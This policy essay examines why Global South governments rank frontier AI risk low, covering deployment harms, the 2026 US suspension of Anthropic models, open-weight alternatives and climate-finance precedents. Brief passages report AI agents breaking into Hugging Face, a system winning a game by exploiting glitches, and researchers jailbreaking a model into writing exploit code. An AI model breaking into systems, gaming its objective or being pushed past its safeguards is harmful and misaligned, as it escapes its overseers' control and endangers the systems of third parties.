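Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a weapon, while deployment risks come from an institution's use of it. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of finance, or an automated welfare system may leave people with no way to appeal. A model could pass every frontier test and still cause such harm.

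Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa, does not dismiss frontier risks, but she complains that the usual safety tools depend on working courts, funded regulators and a press that can expose failures. A company's transparency report, for example, is useful only where somebody can act on it.

She describes types of harm without naming cases, but some cases are documented. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, cite research on AI-powered surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Improving the model would not remove this harm, and making it more accurate would probably make the harm worse.

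Myanmar is an older example. Less than 1 per cent of people there used the internet in 2011, and about 44 per cent did by 2020. People used the new social media platforms to spread hate speech and disinformation, which worsened ethnic violence. This harm did not require the abilities that frontier evaluators test for. It happened because a powerful technology spread much faster than the country developed any means of controlling it.

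A third, less dramatic case comes from Bangladesh, where researchers studied whether algorithms could use mobile phone data to find poor people who qualify for assistance. The World Bank concluded that this was "not yet a solution". A poor family that such an algorithm misses may get no help and never learn why.

These cases support the claim that present harm comes mostly from deployment. But in September, leaders talked far more about access than about protecting citizens from bad uses of AI, and in Uganda and Zimbabwe the state itself is the user at fault. The deployment argument therefore reflects the views of researchers and civil society more than those of the governments whose low ranking of frontier risks it seems to justify.

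### Languages

AI models learn mostly from text in a few languages. The UN's scientific panel found mistranslations of "antibiotics" as "insecticides", and others that confused categories of disease. A bilingual doctor would notice the first error, but a patient reading instructions on a phone might not. Orembo says frontier safety evaluations rarely catch such failures because testers seldom include the languages concerned.

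Poor language coverage also reduces the economic gains from AI. Schindler and colleagues describe Darli AI, a farming assistant that works in 27 languages, 20 of them African. They cite a World Economic Forum figure that farmers are 60 per cent more likely to adopt new techniques when they get advice in their own language. If that is roughly right, a model that handles Yoruba badly loses much of its value to Yoruba-speaking farmers, even if it is safe.

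Training a model to behave better can also change it in other ways. One study that Abungu and colleagues cite found that answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed far more secular values than those from its predecessor, GPT-3. The researchers attributed the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Both models are old now, and the study measured values rather than danger, but developers still have to decide who judges what counts as a good answer.

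Orembo's distinction between model and deployment risks is also hard to maintain for language failures. They occur in a particular setting, but they come from the model, and a laboratory in London could test for them. Adding Hausa or Bengali to an existing frontier test would be much cheaper than building a new institution, and it would address a harm that these countries already face.

### Few staff and little money

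By early 2026, only about a dozen Sub-Saharan African countries had drafted a national AI strategy, according to Schindler and colleagues. Many more have data protection laws, but enforcement is patchy. Kenya, which passed its law in 2019, has made measurable progress. Nigeria passed one in 2023 and still has basic problems with organisation and enforcement. At the end of 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society.

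These governments are unlikely to get more money soon. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports the World Bank's view that the poorest countries enter this period with heavy debts, weak investment and years of stalled development. According to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy.

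A small regulator that concentrated on frontier models would not achieve much on its own, as Abungu and colleagues largely concede. A government could block a dangerous model, but users could get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides where they are connecting from. The government could also try to restrict the computing that runs the model, but the data centres might well be abroad. An official may be able to fix a faulty welfare algorithm in a month, but a month's work on frontier risk would probably change nothing.

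I think this is the best argument for the ranking. It holds even if a minister accepts everything Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council, because it depends on what one government can do, not on how large the danger is. It is much weaker against joint action, where a month's work might contribute one signature among a hundred.

### The case for caring anyway

Abungu, Iradukunda and their co-authors draw the opposite conclusion from the same weaknesses. They argue that "highly capable AI", meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, would harm the Global South most, because its countries have weak institutions, frequent armed conflict, economies that depend on cheap labour, and populations that trust technology. They expected such systems within five to ten years of 2024. The harms they foresee range from lost export income and deadlier wars to lasting dictatorship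 and, if developers lose control of the systems, mass death.

They say openly that the argument rests on expert predictions. That is reasonable for a technology that did not yet exist, but some of the predictions are much better supported than others.

Their labour argument currently looks weakest. They expect companies in rich countries to automate the work they sent abroad, starting with call centres and IT services and moving on to factory work. In most of the data so far, richer countries are more exposed. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, less than a third of the share in rich ones. Schindler and colleagues use a different method and put 13 per cent of Sub-Saharan African jobs at significant risk of replacement. The World Bank also finds that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors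 most exposed to AI.

These figures are based on what current systems can do, so they don't rule out a later shock from much better ones. They also hide large differences between countries. Generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially in firms with global connections, so India has more reason to worry about Abungu's scenario than a country where most people farm.

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) cites the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. If AI made an economy permanently 0.4 per cent larger, as IMF staff estimate for Africa under today's conditions, that gain would take six years to make up for one such attack. Costa Rica is richer than most of Africa and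 the comparison is rough, but it shows that security belongs in any calculation of AI's benefits.

The attackers in 2022 did not need frontier AI, but better models may make such attacks cheaper and more frequent, and the poorest countries have hardly any cyber incident response teams. Putting public services online also creates more to attack. Schindler and colleagues warn that the risk is greatest where governments digitise quickly and security lags behind. A hurried pursuit of the 4 per cent would fit that description.

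In 2024, Abungu and colleagues could cite only small-scale misbehaviour as evidence of loss of control, such as a system that won a game by exploiting glitches. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, though not that this would cause mass death. This evidence applies to every country, so it gives Kenya a particular reason to worry only if Kenya would find it harder to defend itself, which seems likely.

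Their argument about dictatorship has a different problem. Surveillance already happens, and better AI would probably make it cheaper and more thorough, so citizens have good reason to worry. But a government that wants to watch its opponents will not see this as a risk. The authors address their paper to "all stakeholders", including civil society, and governments may be the least receptive of these on this subject.

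Abungu and colleagues suggest that these countries set up expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, adopt national policies that cover it, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already described more direct means. A government could regulate data centres on its territory that are used to train powerful models. It could set rules for local workers who rate models' answers during training and for local developers who modify open-weight models. It could also help write international rules.

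The first three depend on how companies build AI and on having something to regulate. Sub-Saharan Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, so the first is of little use there for now. India and Singapore, which the 2023 paper names, are much better placed. The authors say they argue for the fourth mainly by analogy with earlier negotiations. They have shown that a few of these countries could reduce frontier risk directly, but most would have to work through others.

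### Is it a false choice?

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan also argue that a country need not choose between safety and innovation, because safety work builds trust, trust speeds adoption, and stable rules attract investors. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) make the same case in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* and add that a country with safety laws and trained staff is better prepared to develop an AI industry.

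Most of the support for this comes from analogy. Their best-known example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose success they attribute to its institutional backing and robust security. Both surely helped, but M-PESA also offered cheap payments to people banks had never served, so it's hard to know how much of its success was due to security.

Their other example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They use it to show what happens when a project ignores local risks. The lesson about waste is fair, but a government can decide not to switch on a single plant. People get AI through millions of phones, often without any government decision, so a country that ignores the risks will probably get the technology anyway.

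There is also some evidence against the claim that more trust would increase adoption. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, and the World Bank finds that firms that haven't adopted AI mostly cite lack of knowledge and high costs. Safety rules would do little about either. A serious accident could destroy trust quickly, so preventing one has value, but that doesn't mean more safety would speed adoption now.

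The dispute is partly about what governments have to choose between. The critics are right that governments can write sensible rules and encourage AI at the same time. But money spent on a testing laboratory can't also go to the electricity grid, and one engineer can't work full-time on both. Cybersecurity comes closest to avoiding this trade-off, because the same response team protects a payment system from both ordinary criminals and AI agents.

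### Do their citizens agree?

Surveys consistently find more enthusiasm for AI in developing countries than in rich ones. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which people in developing countries were significantly more optimistic about AI's effect on their lives, and a 2023 study that found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in richer countries. People there who feared some of the risks seemed no less excited. Wiaterek and Perlo cite an April 2025 Reuters story headlined "Emerging Economies Lead the Way in AI Trust".

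This fits the position of governments that want to talk about opportunity first, but it doesn't show that the public shares their ranking, because trust in AI is not a measure of people's priorities. A farmer might trust an AI adviser and also want somebody to test it, or might care far more about the price of fertiliser than about the adviser or the testing. To learn whether citizens rank frontier risk below access, a pollster would have to ask them to rank the two.

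Wiaterek and colleagues see this enthusiasm for AI as an asset that safety rules can protect. Abungu and colleagues think it makes people easier to manipulate, and they note that Brazilians trust AI much more than they understand it. Both views could be right. The evidence also leaves many people out. All four countries in the 2023 study are middle-income, and a poll that recruits its respondents online would miss most Africans, including many of the farmers on whom the IMF staff's larger estimate depends.

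## Why do they fear that safety rules will shut them out?

Governments that expect to gain a lot from AI also stand to lose a lot if others cut off their access. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping referred to this danger. A government can share that concern and still accept that frontier AI is risky, because a safety rule can reduce a real hazard while also limiting which countries and firms can build or use the technology.

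### From safety rule to access barrier

Suppose a law requires a licence to train any model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Regulators find such thresholds convenient because they can apply them before anyone has tested the model. A developer above the threshold must pay for evaluations, document its safeguards, give officials early access and respond to incidents. Most of these costs are fixed, so they are about the same for a company with billions of dollars in revenue as for a public laboratory in Dhaka. They therefore take up a far larger share of the laboratory's budget.

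Anthropic's promises to the US government in June 2026 give some idea of what safety rules could require of developers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, create teams for joint research and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for official use. It was also drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a scale for grading jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. If regulators adopted that scale, late entrants would have to meet a standard that the leading firms had written. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that government approval of models could lead to regulatory capture, with only a few models approved.

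Most developing countries have no developer anywhere near such a threshold, so a licence rule would have little effect on them now. It would matter to India, which wants frontier models of its own.

Limits on open weights would affect many more countries. A ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without paying a fee for each request, and local developers can adapt it to Hausa or Bengali. If regulators stopped developers from publishing weights, countries would have to buy hosted access from a supplier that can refuse them.

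Under security rules, the government of a developer's home country can decide whom the developer serves, and foreign governments have no vote.

A slowdown could lock in today's ranking if it applied to every developer and not only the leaders. A pause on public releases alone would probably be the worst kind for outsiders, because the leading companies could keep using their newest models internally while customers abroad waited.

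Three of these barriers are still mostly predictions, but in June 2026 one state cut the rest of the world off from a frontier model.

### The June 2026 suspension

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. In the Brazilian commentary *Soberania Cognitiva*, Coutinho (2026) counts twelve American companies in that first group. Within ten days, Indian payment firms including Razorpay and Pine Labs were asking for access to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

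On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to customers worldwide, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes it as the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

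| Date, 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department issues its order | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of "trusted partners" | None | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None until the next day | Selected organisations |
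| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Worldwide | Selected organisations, with India still waiting |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

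Anthropic then tested other models, and every one produced the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Other explanations have circulated. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions that Anthropic shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company and quarrelled with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

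Which explanation is right hardly matters to a government in Nairobi or Brasília. The stated danger came from China and Russia, but the order also cut off Kenya and Brazil, with no notice and no date for restoring access. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the order's two legal grounds is a power to tell an individual company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

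The US restored access on conditions set out in Lutnick's letter, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Customers everywhere now use a somewhat more restricted product, on terms that one government negotiated.

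Washington acted alone, under export law, and it rejects global AI governance, so this was not a safety rule of the kind discussed at Bletchley or Paris. But it acted on a finding about a model's safeguards, which is what the sponsors of frontier safety want testers to produce and share. A test result published under the Paris Call could lead to the same response. Better testing could therefore make foreign access less secure unless the sponsors add a supply assurance, a guarantee against being cut off for other reasons.

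### The reaction in India, Africa and Brazil

India responded most visibly to losing access, partly because it is Anthropic's second-largest market, and it asked for both access and safety rules. On 17 June Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the G7 summit in Evian that access to frontier models should be "broad and inclusive", since no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are. According to the official text on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, he also asked for safe-by-design systems and common testing standards, and cited aviation and shipping as fields where shared rules had worked.

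Modi said that "democratic nations" should have these models, which would leave out a good part of the G77. Indian experts asked for something similar after the controls ended. In *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026), the lawyer Nikhil Narendran called for "allied-tier treatment" or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, suggested eligibility by tiers. Both wanted clear rules for joining the trusted group, and neither proposed abolishing it.

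A week after the G7, Indian officials raised the matter in Washington. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said the Americans had given an understanding that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. This did not guarantee that India would get access in the first place, and in early July it still had no access to Mythos 5. Gupta attributes this to export restrictions that remained in force, whereas Anthropic says the government had lifted the controls on both models. The disagreement made little practical difference, because Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over which foreign partners to admit.

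Krishnan's ministry decided not to wait and began testing critical code with other models. He estimated that these were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos but did not say how he measured this. Free Press Journal's *Govt to Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government also asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion. Indian companies were looking at Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Firms that switch may not return, because switching again would require new performance tests, retraining and certification.

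The published African reactions came mostly from analysts and consultants. Toluwani Akinniyi, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, said that many governments think they have acquired AI capability when they have only "temporary permission to use infrastructure controlled by another country". He did not blame Washington for protecting its interests, and urged African states to pool their money in regional centres. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed out that few institutions anywhere had come to depend on such new models, so the immediate damage was slight. She was alarmed by how quickly one government could act.

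This worry predates the June order. According to iAfrica, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies since January 2025 that treat dependence on US technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. In April, Coutinho argued that American law already extended to data and hardware, and that a handful of US companies could restrict models without consulting foreign governments. She described China's legal powers over its own companies as symmetrical.

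The order also applied to rich allies. According to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Washington refused a British request for an exemption, and President Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. This weakens any claim that the order singled out poor countries. It also suggests that good relations with Washington offer limited protection, and poorer countries have fewer alternatives.

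### Chip tiers and what replaced them

An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, explicitly sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. The Biden administration announced it in January 2025. Eighteen close partners of the United States, none of them in the G77, were in the top tier. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and almost entirely shut out. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including India, which could get advanced chips only by licence, according to research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. The rule would also have restricted where companies could deploy frontier models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect.

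The tiers had a security rationale. Chips are easy to resell, so under a ban on sales to China alone, they would still reach China through third countries. But the rule put India, the most populous democracy, in a less trusted tier than Belgium, and a government that was once in the second tier has reason to expect that a future global safety regime might have tiers too.

Washington has since replaced the single published list with separate deals. These include Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, partnerships such as OpenAI for Countries, and a coalition called Pax Silica (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Pax Silica aims to secure supply chains for chips and critical minerals, and offers "trusted partners" access to the whole range of American AI technology. India joined in February 2026, during its own AI summit. According to *India and the United States*,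 from the Singapore research institute ISAS, the White House presents such partnerships as "AI sovereignty", in which countries combine US technology with local data and languages, and contrasts this with treaty-based governance.

This is a clear improvement on the second tier for India, but it may be worse for a country with little to offer a supply chain. The 2025 rule at least made public what each country could have, whereas a government outside the partnerships now has no list or criteria to go by. India was not exempt in June even though it was a partner.

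### The security case

The argument for controls is stronger than these reactions suggest. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and suppliers have long restricted nuclear exports. An attacker with such a model could target systems in any country, and the poorest countries are the least able to respond.

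Restricted release can help countries that don't receive the model. If Microsoft or Google uses it to find and repair a flaw in widely used software, a clinic in Lusaka that runs the software gets the repair too. But nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to check a tax portal written in Kenya or an Indian payment app. The owners of such software need the model, or a trusted tester who has it. This is the best part of Modi's argument. More than 170 technology executives made a similar point when they complained that the June order took strong tools away from defenders.

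Software also tends to get past export controls, and Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that these controls have historically worked far less well on software than on physical goods. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and American companies sold weakened products abroad or left foreign markets. Abdillahi attributes the end of that policy to open-source alternatives, European pressure and commercial demand. African states benefited from the change but had no part in bringing it about. Abdillahi fears a similar split for AI, with full capability in the United States and a weaker version elsewhere. Something close to this already happened with Mythos 5 in late June, when more than 100 American organisations had access and foreign ones did not.

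The same leakage is a reason to worry about open weights. Epoch AI, a research group, reports on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. An export order cannot recall the model because its weights are already public.

### Is the frontier the only route?

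The UN's scientific panel suggests that governments that fear exclusion may not need the frontier models they are being kept from. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel's second thematic brief, published on 22 November 2026, sets out three routes to AI capacity. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. The panel calls the overall productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. It says countries can build expertise with narrow systems made for one task, or adapt open-weight models to local needs, and so avoid many AI risks.

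The panel thinks data is the best investment, because a country can reuse good data across many systems and few funders pay for it. A team could build a useful language model at modest cost by renting computing power and training an open model further on carefully chosen local text. For building a Yoruba-language farming adviser, this is probably a better plan than waiting for access to Mythos.

How much a country gives up depends on how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index of many benchmarks, and estimates it separately for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning developers cannot see the questions.

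| Estimate | What it compares with the closed frontier | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

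The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public scores somewhat overstate how well open models perform. A lag of four to ten months would still hardly matter for crop advice or translation, but it matters much more for a bank whose attackers may have the newer model. The panel's answer is therefore good for most development uses but weak for cyber defence, which India was asking for in June.

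Most of the best open-weight models are also Chinese. A government that adopts them depends less on Washington but relies on Chinese companies to keep releasing new versions. Abdillahi adds that these models may carry content controls aligned with the Chinese state's interests, and Bindra warns that the US may read widespread use of them as a geopolitical signal. Unlike a hosted service, though, a downloaded copy keeps working if relations break down.

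Building a frontier model is out of reach for nearly everyone. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' scientific panel finds that only a handful of actors have ever trained one. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). All other countries share the remaining tenth, and the economist Clemens Fuest puts Europe's share of the total at less than 5 per cent.

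Adapting a small model takes a tiny fraction of this, so the panel's plan is still feasible despite the concentration. But the concentration means rented compute will often come from an American or Chinese company. Abdillahi argues that a data centre on African soil would not fully solve the problem, because US export law generally applies to the technology and the company, wherever the server is. A team that holds its own copy of a model can at least move it to another provider. Caribou's *The Off Switch Problem* concludes from the June order that being able to switch suppliers protects a country better than friendship does.

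But the panel's plan depends on developers continuing to publish weights, and findings like the Firefox one could persuade regulators to stop them. If regulators restricted only the most capable new models, a ministry could keep adapting older ones for schools and farms and would lose little for several years, but India's cyber defenders would lose their fallback for Mythos almost immediately.

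## What did climate and ozone negotiations teach them?

Developing-country governments were arguing about access to technology long before anyone restricted an AI model. In almost forty years of ozone and climate negotiations, they have faced proposals to limit products they were only starting to use, although a few rich countries had caused most of the damage. The ozone agreement gave them money, extra time to comply and half the votes on how to spend the money, and it has mostly held. They got much larger promises on climate, but have argued ever since about whether rich countries kept them.

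The UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, broke down on 22 November 2026, the day before the AI safety summit opened in Bridgetown. Speaking in Bridgetown on the day of the breakdown, Guterres said that the countries which did least to cause the climate crisis could not be left to face its worst effects alone, according to allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026). How far the climate experience shaped these governments' positions on AI is partly a guess. But the G77 negotiates on both subjects, and several of its members' requests on AI, such as DR Congo's for a capacity-building fund, have close precedents in the climate and ozone regimes.

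### The ozone terms

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known were CFCs, cheap gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Developing countries used very little of them per person but expected to use much more as their citizens bought refrigerators.

The first concession to developing countries was extra time to comply. The Montreal Protocol's *Article 5*, published by UNEP, lets a developing country that uses less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person a year meet each limit ten years late, provided it stays below that level. The first real limit for these countries was a freeze on CFC use in 1999, which edie covered in *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*.

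The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and an amendment banned exports to them from 1993. Since most large producers had joined, a country that stayed out would lose its foreign suppliers and customers. It could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway.

China and India still stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. They wanted help with the cost of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, whose patents belonged mainly to Western firms. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, a law-journal article, traces the treaty's fund to this kind of hesitation among developing countries.

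The parties to the Montreal Protocol met developing countries' main demand in London in June 1990. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) had proposed a three-year trial, but the amended treaty made the mechanism permanent. A Multilateral Fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, and UNEP's text of Article 10 requires contributions to be additional to other aid.

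To stop using CFCs, a factory that makes refrigerators needs new equipment, a different coolant and some retraining. The Fund pays the extra cost of switching, for types of cost that the parties have agreed to cover. The rules published by UNEP take into account any savings the factory makes by switching, and describe the payments as an incentive to adopt the new technology early. The owner would have to pay for any expansion of the factory.

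The executive committee of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. At the World Bank, votes depend largely on shareholding. *Financing environmental policies in the South* describes equal voting as "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

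Paragraph 5 of Article 5, as amended in London, also tied developing countries' ability to meet the limits to delivery of the promised finance and technology. A government that has taken all practicable steps but can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. According to UNEP, the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do. The amendment also required the parties to review by 1995 how well the finance and technology transfer were working, and to revise the timetable if necessary.

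The Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, and donors agreed to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

The terms have worked well for a long time. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that 147 developing countries were, as a group, ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. The Fund had a good deal of money left over. The agency, a campaigning group, regards this as a missed opportunity and is also concerned that reported production of HCFCs has exceeded reported consumption every year since 2014. Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

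### Common but differentiated responsibilities

At the 1990 London meeting, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher urged governments to build on the Montreal Protocol and write a climate convention by 1992, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Governments met that deadline, but the convention they opened for signature at Rio de Janeiro adopted the ozone treaty's idea of fairness without most of the mechanisms for carrying it out.

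Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share a duty to act, but those that caused more harm or have more means must do more. The Rio climate convention adds that developed countries should take the lead. Its Article 4.7, like a clause in the Montreal Protocol, makes developing countries' performance depend on finance and technology from rich ones. The clause had little effect because the convention gave developing countries no dated limits. If the money didn't arrive, they had no significant obligation to suspend, so rich countries didn't have to worry that they would.

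Governments applied the principle most strictly in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which set binding emission targets for developed and former communist countries but none for developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that the United States should not sign any agreement that bound rich countries unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The resolution also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

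Developing countries had won the exemption from emissions targets that they wanted, but in a treaty that did not bind the United States, then the largest emitter. The exemption became harder to defend after China, which still had no target, overtook the United States in annual carbon dioxide emissions in about 2006. Rich countries could fairly complain that the list of exempt countries was permanent and dated from 1992, even though China's emissions per person remained much lower than America's.

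At Copenhagen in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of an accord late in the talks, and a somewhat larger group finished it. Governments that had not been in the room, including Tuvalu, Venezuela and Sudan, which then chaired the G77, objected. The full conference only "took note" of the document. The substance of the accord lasted despite these objections, because it invited both rich and developing countries to list their own climate pledges and promised $100 billion a year.

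The Paris Agreement of 2015 made those self-chosen pledges universal. Each country must submit a pledge and update it every five years, but is not legally required to achieve it. The agreement keeps the old principle but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances". Almost every state could join on these terms because none had to accept a target set by others. Leaving is equally easy, and the United States did so in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

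*Accommodating the Interests of Developing Countries in the Climate Change Regime* cites the negotiation scholar Lawrence Susskind's three basic obstacles to global cooperation: the split between North and South, national sovereignty and a lack of incentives. The Paris Agreement worked around the sovereignty problem and eased the North-South split, but relied mostly on peer pressure and money for incentives.

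### The hundred billion dollars

In 2009, rich countries promised to "mobilise" $100 billion a year by 2020. They could count loans as well as grants, and private investment that their public money had attracted. They never agreed how much each of them owed.

The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that official climate finance passed the goal two years late, reaching $115.9 billion in 2022 and $136.7 billion in 2024. The target took no account of inflation. In 2009 US prices, the 2024 total was worth about $93 billion.

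*The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched promises in official records to the payments made against them to try to find out how much of this money had been paid. The three work for ONE Data, part of an anti-poverty campaign.

| Climate finance from developed countries, 2024 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Official total | 136.7 |
| Export credits and private finance | −35.1 |
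| Public finance missing from the providers' own project records | −11.9 |
| Commitments in excess of payments | −29.2 |
| Payments they could trace | 60.4 |

(The figures don't sum exactly because of rounding.) The result somewhat overstates the shortfall. About half of the $29.2 billion is still to come, because large projects pay out over many years, and some development banks don't publish their payments. Even so, a finance minister cannot pay for this year's flood defences with money that has only been committed.

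The money also goes disproportionately to countries that can borrow. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports that low-income countries received only 7 per cent of the total and that most of the public finance was loans. According to the OECD, finance for low-income countries fell from a peak of $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024. Adaptation (preparing for the effects of warming) received a quarter of the total, down from a third in 2020. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* attributes the recent growth to private finance and development banks, not to more direct funding from governments.

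At Baku in 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and Thwaites (2026) explains in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* that this figure was kept only as a wider target covering all public and private sources. The conference president declared the deal adopted before India could speak, and India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then rejected it as an "optical illusion". A year later, the G77 and China were still calling the sum insufficient, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025).

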